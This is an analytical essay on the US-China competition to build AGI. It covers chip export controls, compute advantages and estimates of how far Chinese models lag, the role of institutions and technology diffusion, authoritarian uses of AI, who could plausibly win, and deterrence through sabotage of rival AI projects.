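In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it said would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese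 customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to judge the rule's effect.

Huawei makes about 25 times less compute than Nvidia, but China as a whole has only about seven times less than the United States, partly because it also uses foreign chips. The two ratios measure different things, since Nvidia sells worldwide and China's total includes chips from earlier years. Still, the difference suggests that much of China's compute comes from abroad, and that a government able to enforce export controls strictly could widen the US lead considerably.

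The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure, because nobody knows how good they would have been without the controls. Chinese executives complain about the chip shortage. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith listed leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek among those who had described it publicly. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei chips had delayed the model. Huawei's chips have since become more useful for running models. In December 2026 DeepSeek said the chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

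Looser export controls could change the balance quickly. Nvidia's H200 chip is slightly newer than the H100, with about the same processing power and more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which favours strict controls, calculates that Chinese laboratories with access to this generation of chips could match American training clusters by spending 50 percent more. A government could easily afford the extra cost, so the controls work mainly by limiting how many chips China can get at any price.

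### Whether spending predicts rank

Spending predicts the order of the three big economies quite well. The United States spends the most and has the best models, and China comes second in both. Spending is much less useful for ranking companies. Google has a quarter of the world's compute, but its best model scored below those of Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are among the biggest spenders, but none of them makes one of the very best models. Amazon and Microsoft rent much of what they build to other companies, including their partners Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of their spending helps those companies compete.

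Successful labs also attract money. Anthropic had little compute in 2023 by today's standards, and its annualised spending has since risen about 90-fold. Customers and investors paid for this largely because its models were good, so a strong correlation between spending and rank would not prove that the spending came first.

Chinese models trail the leading models by months while using a small fraction of the compute, which is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the view that compute decides everything. Distillation is part of the explanation. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit Chinese laboratories with making better use of the chips they have.

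Some claims about cheap Chinese models are exaggerated. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final, successful training run, as Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress in 2025. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the further training that came afterwards. Many people took the figure in January 2025 to be the price of a frontier model. DeepSeek had to pay for the earlier experiments, though a company repeating its work could skip many of them because DeepSeek had published what it learned.

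Even so, a follower with much less compute can be only a short time behind the leader. Epoch AI estimates that better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold every year. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a follower's compute grows at that rate and it adopts new methods as they appear, its effective compute grows about 20-fold a year (6 × 3.3). If the leader has g times as much compute, the follower needs log g / log 20 years to reach the leader's current level.

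| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if the follower's compute grows 3.3-fold a year | Lag if it doesn't grow at all |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 8 months | 13 months |
| 11 times | 10 months | 16 months |
| 25 times | 13 months | 22 months |

The American advantage is about sevenfold, so this rough calculation gives a lag of eight months. Wang estimates the actual lag at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026) also gives nine months as the upper end in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Raschka puts the best Chinese open-weight model three months behind, well below the predicted lag, perhaps because of distillation or because American companies hold models back before releasing them.

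So compute does seem to predict a laboratory's position in the race, but to add a year to its lead over a follower whose compute is also growing, a laboratory would need to make its compute advantage 20 times larger. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls and less distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study in which stricter controls leave the United States with 11 times China's compute. Based on the figures in the table, that advantage alone would give a lead of 10 to 16 months.

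The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that new methods spread at once. Most of the follower's progress comes from the sixfold improvement in methods, and a leader that kept its methods secret could deny the follower much of that progress. The leader would also find better methods faster. Anthropic argues that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic has a stake in this argument, and Raschka's lags show no clear sign of compounding so far, but compounding could begin once AI systems do most of the research.

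The leader could also extend its lead if training became too expensive for anyone else. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China doesn't need as many chips as the United States as long as it has enough for a frontier training run. At the time, about 100,000 chips were enough. If current trends continue, a single model will need millions by 2030, and a country with a small share of the world's chips might have to give nearly all its chips to one laboratory.

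### Cheaper AI and larger AI workforces

The price of using AI is falling even faster than the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

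The falling price of running AI models helps followers offer last year's abilities very cheaply, which is good enough for many customers. It doesn't reduce the leader's advantage in the number of AI workers it can run. Suppose two laboratories have equally good models, but one has seven times as much compute and so can run seven times as many copies. If the price falls 13-fold, both can run 13 times as many copies as before, and the ratio is still seven to one.

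Seven times as many AI researchers would probably not make seven times as many discoveries, since they would sometimes duplicate one another's work and often have to wait for experiments to finish. But experiments need compute, as the AI researchers do, so a laboratory short of chips would run fewer researchers and wait longer for experiments.

Counts of H100-equivalents may exaggerate China's weakness in chips. Running a model often depends more on how fast memory can deliver data than on how fast the processor can calculate. Epoch AI finds that, per dollar, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but that the two may be equal in memory bandwidth. However, Huawei can't get enough memory to make many 950DTs.

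A Chinese developer can also use other companies' chips by releasing a model's weights, which lets cloud companies anywhere run the model for their customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread this way. This brings the developer users, but it doesn't give it a private workforce of AI researchers.

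### Which measure matters when

The most informative measure at present is how much compute a single laboratory can use for training and experiments. National totals are misleading when a country's chips are split among many companies, as they are in both the United States and China. Gross domestic product is a poor guide to AI compute. The European Union produces about a sixth of the world's output but has less than a twentieth of its AI compute, while the United Arab Emirates, with a much smaller economy, is building data centres faster than anyone else in the comparison by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

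Over the next few years, the speed of construction will matter more than current capacity, since today's chips and buildings will soon be a small part of the total. The United States has the chips but may struggle to power them. China has several times as much generating capacity and can use some of it to make up for worse chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese data center at Horinger has about 170 megawatts of power for its 81,000 H100-equivalents. The figures for Abilene, in Texas, imply roughly two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. China has enough power to run less efficient data centers, but extra power doesn't replace chips that Huawei can't make.

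GDP starts to matter when spending on compute becomes too large for companies to finance. The biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of American GDP. If that tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach about 18 percent, and only a government could mobilise so much of the economy. A large economy could then outspend a small one that had kept up until that point, if the large one could still buy chips.

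If AI takes over research, how much research a country can do would depend mainly on its compute for running AI workers, because each additional chip adds to the research workforce as soon as it starts running. It would no longer need more PhD graduates to do more research, which would remove one of China's advantages.

Manufacturing and energy would matter most once AI could direct robots and factories to build more robots and factories, as in Davidson's account of how one country might outgrow the rest of the world. China accounts for more than a quarter of world manufacturing, well ahead of the United States. A country with such a lead might reach AGI a few months late and still expand its industry faster than the winner, unless the winner had used those months to stop it.

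## What institutions contribute, and whether good ones win

Two countries with the same money and chips could still get very different results from them, because their laws, universities, ministries and companies differ. These institutions contribute four main strengths to a race for AGI:

- innovation, or finding better methods and turning them into working systems
- mobilisation, or concentrating money, people and electricity on one goal
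- secrecy, or keeping rivals from copying the results
- diffusion, or getting the technology into use throughout the economy and the armed forces

Few political systems are good at all four. Scientists who can publish freely and change employers will probably discover more, but they also take secrets with them when they leave. A government that can order a company to build a power station may be bad at persuading thousands of small firms to use new software. More secretive governments also don't necessarily have more secretive AI companies. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, while several Chinese companies publish theirs, even though China's government is far more secretive.

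### The hopeful argument

Many people in democracies hope that the institutions they value also make a country strong. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make the best-known case for this in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). They call institutions inclusive if many people share political power, the state is strong enough to enforce the law, and anyone can own property and start a business. Extractive institutions let a small elite take wealth from everyone else. Under inclusive institutions, inventors expect to keep much of what they earn, and established companies can't easily stop newcomers from replacing them. An extractive elite often blocks new technology for fear that it will upset the political order too.

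*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) gives a military example of that fear. Napoleon won a string of victories with mass armies, yet many European states failed to copy him because such armies threatened the hierarchy within their own forces.

Applied to AGI, the argument has three steps.

1. Accountable institutions produce more innovation and wealth.
2. The actor with more innovation and wealth usually wins the race.
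3. So the winner will probably have accountable institutions.

There is good evidence that institutions affect wealth, but the effect may be too small to settle a race. In the extreme case, North and South Korea shared a culture and history until 1945, and South Koreans are now more than 20 times as rich as North Koreans. Most differences are far smaller. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent after 25 years. If this meant that an undemocratic rival of the same size paid 20 percent more for each unit of effort, the democracy would win a lottery contest 55 percent of the time and an all-pay auction 58 percent. Size can also outweigh institutions, which helps a country as populous as China.

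The record in AI fits the argument only partly. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had 40 notable AI models in 2024, China had 15 and Europe had three. Most European countries have inclusive institutions, so such institutions are not enough to make a country a leader in AI. China is a harder case for Acemoglu and Robinson. They accept that an extractive government can produce growth for a while, particularly by adopting technology from elsewhere, but they predicted in 2012 that China's growth would run out unless its politics opened up. Growth has slowed since then, but Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, and distillation explains only part of their success.

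Openness seems to help the United States attract people. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. An open country can therefore benefit from another country's schools, as long as it lets the graduates in. An analysis in The Republic of Agora (2026) also counts the rule of law and intellectual property rights among the foundations of technological leadership, but it includes coordination between government and business too, and an autocracy can be good at that.

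AI may also give elites less to fear than earlier technologies did. Railways and factories created new classes of people who wanted a share of power, but AI could make a ruler less dependent on other people, which would give an autocrat more reason to adopt it. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) finds that authoritarian governments are already using AI to search messages, bank records and drone footage far faster than human officers could. It reports that the average score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and attributes much of the rise to AI.

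### The case for central direction

Inclusive institutions mostly help with innovation and diffusion. A government that directs its companies may be better at mobilisation, because it can finance a project through years of losses and settle quarrels between agencies.

Segal, who studies technology and security at the Council on Foreign Relations, has little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party commands the country's technology companies, even though the companies' interests sometimes differ from the party's. The party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it. It also tries to get technologies such as AI to the armed forces faster, under a policy called military-civil fusion. Segal considers the stability of this relationship one of China's competitive advantages.

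Washington controls much less of the money. By Segal's figures, the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion the year before. He wants the government to build strong relations with AI companies, and sees the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that it hasn't yet done so. But he doesn't want Washington to imitate Beijing, warning that too much interference could slow innovation and make allies distrust American technology.

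Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably "direct more talent, capital, and focus" to military uses. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and was arguing for tighter export controls. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the claim in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He measured how efficiently each country shares technologies, facilities and personnel between its military and industry, and found China significantly behind.

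Segal describes who gives the orders, while Ding measures the results. A party can firmly control its companies and still get less from them than the Pentagon gets through contracts. Ding's measure seems more relevant to a long competition, but control might matter more in a crisis, when a government wants every chip in the country in one place by next month.

Beijing may not be using its power to pursue AGI. In a commentary that accompanies Di Dongsheng's *China's AI Strategy*, a specialist on Chinese technology policy says the leadership seems to prefer putting AI to practical use over pursuing superintelligence. If that is right, the party's ability to mobilise companies won't help China reach AGI first unless the party changes its mind, which a centralised government could do quickly.

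### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

Ding thinks people worry too much about who develops a new technology first. Speaking to The Wire China, he divided technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical application) and diffusion (its spread among users). He thinks analysts of international politics often stop at innovation. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that in each of three industrial revolutions, the country that became the leading economic power was the one that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, across its whole economy.

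Suppose one country has the newest AI, which makes the firms that use it 50 percent more productive, but only a fifth of its economy uses it, so its output rises by 10 percent. A second country has older AI that raises productivity by only 30 percent, but three fifths of its economy uses it, so its output rises by 18 percent. Most of an economy lies outside the leading sectors, which attract attention because they make impressive products.

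Ding's main warning is Japan, which led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s and which prominent Americans expected to overtake the United States. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that productivity in Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with that of their American counterparts, but productivity in industries that used a lot of it fell far behind. Ding blames slow diffusion for only part of Japan's stagnation in the 1990s, when other things also went wrong, including the collapse of a huge property bubble.

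Ding thinks diffusion mainly requires education and training that give many people the relevant engineering skills. A few brilliant inventors are much less use, because somebody has to fit the technology to every hospital, warehouse and tax office. He thinks China is weak at diffusion, and in *China's AI Implementation Gap* he points to a shortage of skilled workers, regulatory obstacles and the limited use of earlier information technologies. For instance, China has large cloud computing companies, but he puts the share of Chinese businesses that use the cloud at half the American share.

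Ding expects party control to make this worse. Central planning can work well for high-speed rail, which a government can build line by line. But a general-purpose technology has to reach small and medium-sized businesses, and he thinks market forces do this better than officials can. China's "AI Plus" plan will soon test his view. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the plan aims for AI to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027. If that happened and productivity rose with it, Ding's view of party-led development would look wrong. If officials met the target by counting every office with a chatbot, the result would be very weak evidence either way.

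### When diffusion would stop mattering

Diffusion matters in Ding's theory because a technology has little effect on national power until many people use it. Superintelligence could change this. A laboratory that built an AI that did AI research could keep improving it without anyone else using it. If the AI then found a way to disarm rivals, its owner could win before most of the economy had adopted it.

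Ding accepts that AI could differ from earlier technologies in this way, especially if it speeds up its own development, but he doubts that organisations could keep up. His example is an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the environment the AI agents worked in. He reasons that if three engineers at a leading AI company had to reorganise this much, an entire economy or army will need a long time. A reader replied that Ding wasn't taking seriously the possibility of massive improvement in a surprisingly short time.

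The reader has a point, because cleaning up after AI agents is cognitive work, which AGI could by definition do. An AI system that could join a company like a new employee would also require much less reorganisation than electric motors did. Ding's argument is stronger for military uses. He found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. But Anthropic has argued that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. That seems most plausible for hacking, which needs little new equipment.

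Ding's theory would become irrelevant only if superintelligence arrived quickly, stayed with its owner and gave that owner decisive power through a narrow use. If any of these conditions failed, rivals would have time to copy it, and the country that used it most widely would gain most. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, published in AI Frontiers, similarly argues that one side could pull far ahead only after a breakthrough it could defend, which it considers unlikely.

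Diffusion could also make a lead permanent, even without an intelligence explosion. In the development flywheel that Sytsma describes, wide use of AI generates the experience that improves it, so a country that was unusually good at diffusion at home might keep pulling away from its rivals. Ding would then have been right about how to win but wrong that the next industrial revolution would give others another chance.

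### Loyalty, competence and AI

Dictators need capable subordinates to govern well, but those subordinates are also better able to overthrow them. The general who wins wars, for example, is the person best placed to lead a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to pick people for loyalty over talent, and their governments make worse decisions as a result. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off, and it is one reason to expect autocracies to lose a technological race.

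AI might help rulers who fear betrayal by talented officials. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an argument that Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier made in *Foreign Affairs* that October. They argue that a ruler can use AI to watch officials more closely, which makes it safer to employ talented ones, or can replace officials with AI so that nobody is left to betray him.

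Governments have used AI to monitor officials and, more recently, proposed replacing them with it. A Chinese system called Zero Trust searched for corruption by matching records across more than 150 official databases, and it flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or favouritism towards relatives. Local governments began to drop it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was catching. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither statement shows that AI can do the work.

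Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that rulers can escape depending on other people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it honestly. The engineers also decide which warnings reach the ruler. If they had already made a deal with a challenger, they could delay the alerts by a few hours during a revolt. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later sold the throne to the highest bidder. The Russian government already seems aware of this dependence. When IT specialists fled the country in 2022, it responded with tax breaks, subsidised mortgages and exemptions from military service.

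Most autocracies will also have to rent AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will run the UAE's huge new data centre. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for every customer until the end of the month. A ruler who relied on those models to run half the government would have lost access to them during that time.

More surveillance doesn't always make a ruler safer, either. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI (2026)* describes a dilemma in deciding how suspicious someone must seem before a system raises the alarm. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are plotting against the government.

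| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plotters flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Plotters flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Innocent people flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Plotters missed | 100 | 500 |

With the low threshold, the police have 11 innocent suspects for every plotter, and arresting them all would create new enemies. With the high threshold, half the plotters go free. Better AI would reduce both kinds of error, but the ruler would still have to trade one against the other. Lian (2026) adds in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that detecting a threat doesn't stop it, because police officers and soldiers still have to make the arrests, and they can shirk, disobey or change sides.

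These doubts apply best to AI that still needs people. Gunitsky reports that a prominent AI researcher told him AI systems would soon run themselves. AGI could replace the engineers, and robots could eventually replace the soldiers. A ruler might then depend on nobody if the AI were loyal, but its loyalty would be very hard to check without engineers.

AI cannot yet replace the scientists who build the first AGI, so an autocrat who wants to win the race must trust them while they work, however suspicious he is of talented people. AI is therefore likely to help him more with staying in power afterwards than with building AGI first.

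### Atomic bombs and Soviet computers

The Manhattan Project at first seems to support the hopeful argument that good institutions win. A democracy built the first atomic bomb, with crucial help from scientists who had fled Nazi Germany and fascist Italy. Germany had driven out many of its best physicists because they were Jewish, a particularly brutal case of putting ideology before competence.

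But the United States did not win the race to the atomic bomb by being open. The army ran the Manhattan Project. At its peak the project employed 130,000 people, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Most members of Congress didn't know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. The American case shows that a democracy can use the methods of a command economy for a few years and then give most of them up. In 1946 Congress moved nuclear research from the army to a civilian commission.

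The Soviet Union then did well at the kind of work that autocracies should do badly, according to the hopeful argument. It was much poorer than the United States and had just lost more than 20 million people in the war, yet it tested an atomic bomb in 1949. It was helped by the American proof that a bomb was possible, a design passed on by spies, and Stalin's power to give the project whatever it needed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites the four-year American monopoly as one reason to doubt that anyone could keep AGI to themselves.

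Stalin also eased the trade-off between loyalty and competence when he badly wanted a result. In 1948 his government banned modern genetics as bourgeois, and officials were planning a similar campaign against modern physics. According to a story Soviet physicists later told, the bomb project's scientific director warned that without relativity and quantum mechanics there would be no bomb. The campaign's main conference never took place. Biologists had nothing comparable to bargain with, and Soviet genetics took decades to recover.

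Computing went differently. A team in Kyiv led by Sergei Lebedev had a working electronic computer by the early 1950s, one of the first in continental Europe, and Soviet engineers later designed some good machines. But by the end of the 1960s, the government had decided to copy IBM's. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to manage the planned economy, but rival ministries protecting their own territory helped stop it. Ding cites the Soviet Union as a country that could pioneer new technologies but had no decentralised markets to spread them quickly. Western export controls also held Soviet computing back, so institutions were not the only cause.

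The two Soviet cases probably turned out differently in large part because the tasks differed. The bomb was a single, well-defined goal with one customer, and a few hundred weapons were enough to change the balance of power. Computers were useful only if thousands of factories and offices found their own uses for them through trial and error.

AGI has features of both a government bomb project and a commercial technology. One laboratory might build it under a single chain of command. But that laboratory would need chips from a supply chain that spans several countries and a dozen industries, and private customers have so far paid for much of the work. If developers need those suppliers and customers until AGI is built, open economies should have the advantage. If someone demonstrates AGI and others need only copy it, the Soviet bomb suggests that a determined autocracy could do so within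 a few years.

### When the winner no longer needs its citizens

The hopeful argument is about the institutions a winner has when it wins, so it supports conclusions about the future only if those institutions survive. Acemoglu and Robinson have themselves argued that elites often extended the vote because people were threatening to revolt and repression looked harder than reform. This is a reason to worry, because AGI could make repression easy and people's work unnecessary.

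80,000 Hours makes the economic side of this case. Democratic governments are supposed to serve their citizens, but they also benefit from doing so, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Suppose taxes on work provide 80 percent of a government's revenue, and mistreating people would make them produce a quarter less. Mistreatment would then cost the government 20 percent of its revenue. If AI did most of the work and taxes on people's labour provided only 5 percent of revenue, the same mistreatment would cost the government little more than 1 percent.

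Oil provides a partial precedent. The governments of several Gulf monarchies get most of their money from oil and gas and have never had to bargain with taxpayers for it. Their rulers remain unaccountable, though many treat their citizens generously. Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 and stayed a democracy. Political scientists still argue over how much oil helps autocrats, but the contrast suggests that strong, accountable institutions can survive the arrival of a large income that doesn't come from voters. But the Norwegian state still relied on its people, who paid high taxes, staffed the ministries and served in the army.

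Retired people are a more encouraging example. Most no longer work, and many cost the state more than they pay in tax, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. In principle, a whole population could live like this, with elections giving everyone a claim on what AI produced. 80,000 Hours warns that very fast progress could make election cycles too slow to have much influence. Votes also matter only if officials count them honestly and the police, the army and the losing side all accept the result.

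At present, one safeguard against the abuse of government power depends on large numbers of officials. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate as quiet guardians of democracy, and fears that leaders will use AI surveillance to root them out. The same behavior frustrates dictators. An elected leader who used AI to make the civil service perfectly obedient would make government more efficient but remove one of the checks on abusing it.

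Strikes and protests could also lose their force, because a group can't put pressure on a ruler by withdrawing cooperation the ruler no longer needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people who seized power could replace striking workers with AI, and later replace their own supporters too.

AI could also help citizens. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines people using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Feldstein and Joshi give recent cases in which digital technology helped people bring down leaders. In Hungary, exposing corruption helped voters remove a powerful incumbent, and in Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters organised on social media and forced leaders from office. These outcomes also depended on other people's decisions, since Hungarian officials counted the votes and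 Bangladeshi generals chose not to have their soldiers fire on the crowds.

An automated army would refuse unlawful orders only if someone had built it to. A democracy that won the race would therefore need to decide whom its AI systems obey, and when they refuse, while it still had human officials and soldiers who could refuse orders.

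## Which country or coalition could win

The third premise of the case for winning is that observers can identify the plausible winners. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, RAND researchers Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) tried to do this by describing four futures and discussing them with technologists, policymakers and scholars. Some of what they wrote can now be checked.

- American companies lead. Washington barely regulates them and buys what they invent.
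- The American government, perhaps with close allies, takes over the chips, data centres, algorithms and talent.
- China announces a breakthrough, after Western policymakers have played down its progress.
- Governments, companies and universities in many countries form a consortium that pools money and computing power.

The first future is closest to what has happened since. The experts also thought China was highly unlikely to make a major advance of its own but might use AI better than the United States, and many people still think so.

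Pavel and colleagues did fairly well at picking countries, but worse at picking organisations and at seeing which input would be scarce. In their Chinese scenario, the breakthrough came from Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but the best-known Chinese models now come from companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. They also wrote that computing power was widely available and that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control, although the US government had already been restricting chip sales to China for a year.

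### The candidates

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS, describes how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. In his framework, a country that gets AGI still has to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and a rival with a slightly worse system could be better at this.

The United States is strongest in the first stage. Its companies have the best models and most of the world's AI compute, so if AI takes over research, they could run far more automated researchers than anyone else. But it would struggle to win alone, because its chip supply depends on foreign companies. If the US government fell out with those companies, or China blockaded Taiwan, American labs would have to rely mostly on the chips they already had until more chip factories opened in the United States.

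The United States and its allies would together control most of the chip supply chain and, by Davidson's figures, slightly more than half of world output. Amodei's "entente" of democracies is a plan for this kind of victory. The main obstacle is trust, since the shutdown of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 may make allies fear that Washington would cut them off from AGI too. The United States could also take a joint victory for itself once it no longer needed its allies.

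China could win by surprise, or by following the leader closely and building faster. The second route seems more plausible, given China's strength in manufacturing and electricity. Its main obstacle is the shortage of chips, which would limit both its research and the number of AI workers it could run.

Middle powers are countries such as France, India, Japan and South Korea, which have money and skilled people but no leading AI laboratory. Segal reports that many of them hope to gain an advantage in one part of the technology, such as chips or energy, and that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Together, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could stop almost anyone from making advanced chips, but that wouldn't give them AGI. They would also find it hard to use this power against Washington, since they all rely on American military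 support. Even people who advise middle powers tend to have modest ambitions for them. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), which sets out four scenarios, refers in its title to surviving the race rather than winning it.

The race may also have no winner. This would happen if leads stayed short, or if different countries led in different areas and none could dominate the rest. The main threat to this outcome is an intelligence explosion that one country keeps to itself.

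Each of these predictions could turn out to be wrong, and some of the evidence would be visible in advance.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The United States wins alone | Chinese models stay a few months behind through 2028 even though the gap in compute widens |
| The United States and its allies win | Allied governments come to rely on Chinese models, or chip suppliers refuse to follow American export rules |
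| China wins | Its chip output stays at a few percent of Nvidia's and its best models fall more than a year behind |
| Middle powers win | AI takes over most AI research before any of them has a frontier model |
| Nobody wins | One country's lead grows for several years in a row and its laboratories stop selling their best models |

On present evidence, an American laboratory is the most likely to build AGI first. There is much less evidence that the United States could then keep it from everyone else.

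### Anthropic's two scenarios

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to exist. In the first, Washington has tightened its chip controls and made it harder for Chinese companies to distil American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and most of the world runs on American AI. Washington also has more leverage over Beijing in talks on trade and AI safety.

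In the second scenario, the United States has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has deployed them across its economy and military faster than the democracies have deployed theirs. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world, offering second-tier but cheap models. China can export older chips because it meets part of its own demand with American chips.

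Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models with better adoption and distribution. This is close to Stokes's view that a country has to convert AGI into power.

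Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would deprive its Chinese competitors of chips, stop them from learning from its models and help American companies find customers abroad. Its choice of scenarios also favours those policies. America leads in the scenario where Washington acts, and China catches up in the one where it doesn't. Anthropic does not describe a 2028 in which Washington tightens the controls and Chinese laboratories keep up anyway, or one in which the United States gets its lead and abuses it.

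However, the company expects an ongoing contest for advantage, which is not quite the winner-take-all argument. It says that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". An ongoing contest is easier to defend than a winner-take-all race, because a lead of a year or two could be useful even if it didn't last, but it also lowers the stakes.

### Whether the losers would allow it

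In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI and joined Meta a few months later. Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition in AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

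Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If one of them looked like a bid for dominance, the state could secretly corrupt a training run, then openly hack the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Since each side would know the other could do this, neither would expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so neither would try. The three thought something like this already existed. To make it more stable, they wanted governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and consider letting rivals inspect them.

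For this to work, a state must be able to tell what its rival is doing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling units, but they can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. A laboratory might also make its breakthrough by finding a better method, without putting up any new buildings.

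Governments would also have to agree, at least roughly, on what counts as a bid for dominance. An intelligence explosion might not have an obvious beginning. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had driven much faster progress since about the summer. American companies have already started to cross the red line if governments draw it there, but a rival that waits for a clearer sign may wait too long.

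Even a state that knew exactly what was happening might be afraid to attack. Suppose a government considers being dominated and fighting a major war equally bad, and an attack would raise the risk of war by 20 percentage points. The government has a reason to attack only if doing so would reduce the risk of domination by more than 20 points.

| Stage of the rival's project | Chance of domination if left alone | Chance that an attack stops it | Reduction in risk |
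|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 80% | 4 points |
| Middle | 40% | 60% | 24 points |
| Late | 60% | 20% | 12 points |

In this made-up example, the government would attack only in the middle stage. Before then, the danger seems too remote, and afterward the rival has copied its model to many places and has better AI to defend them. The threat of attack wouldn't deter a rival that could hide the middle stage or get through it quickly.

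Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, because the victim might not notice it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, without any sabotage. A few extra failures might therefore not stand out. But an attack that nobody notices can only delay a project. To deter a project, a state has to let its rival know that it can and will attack.

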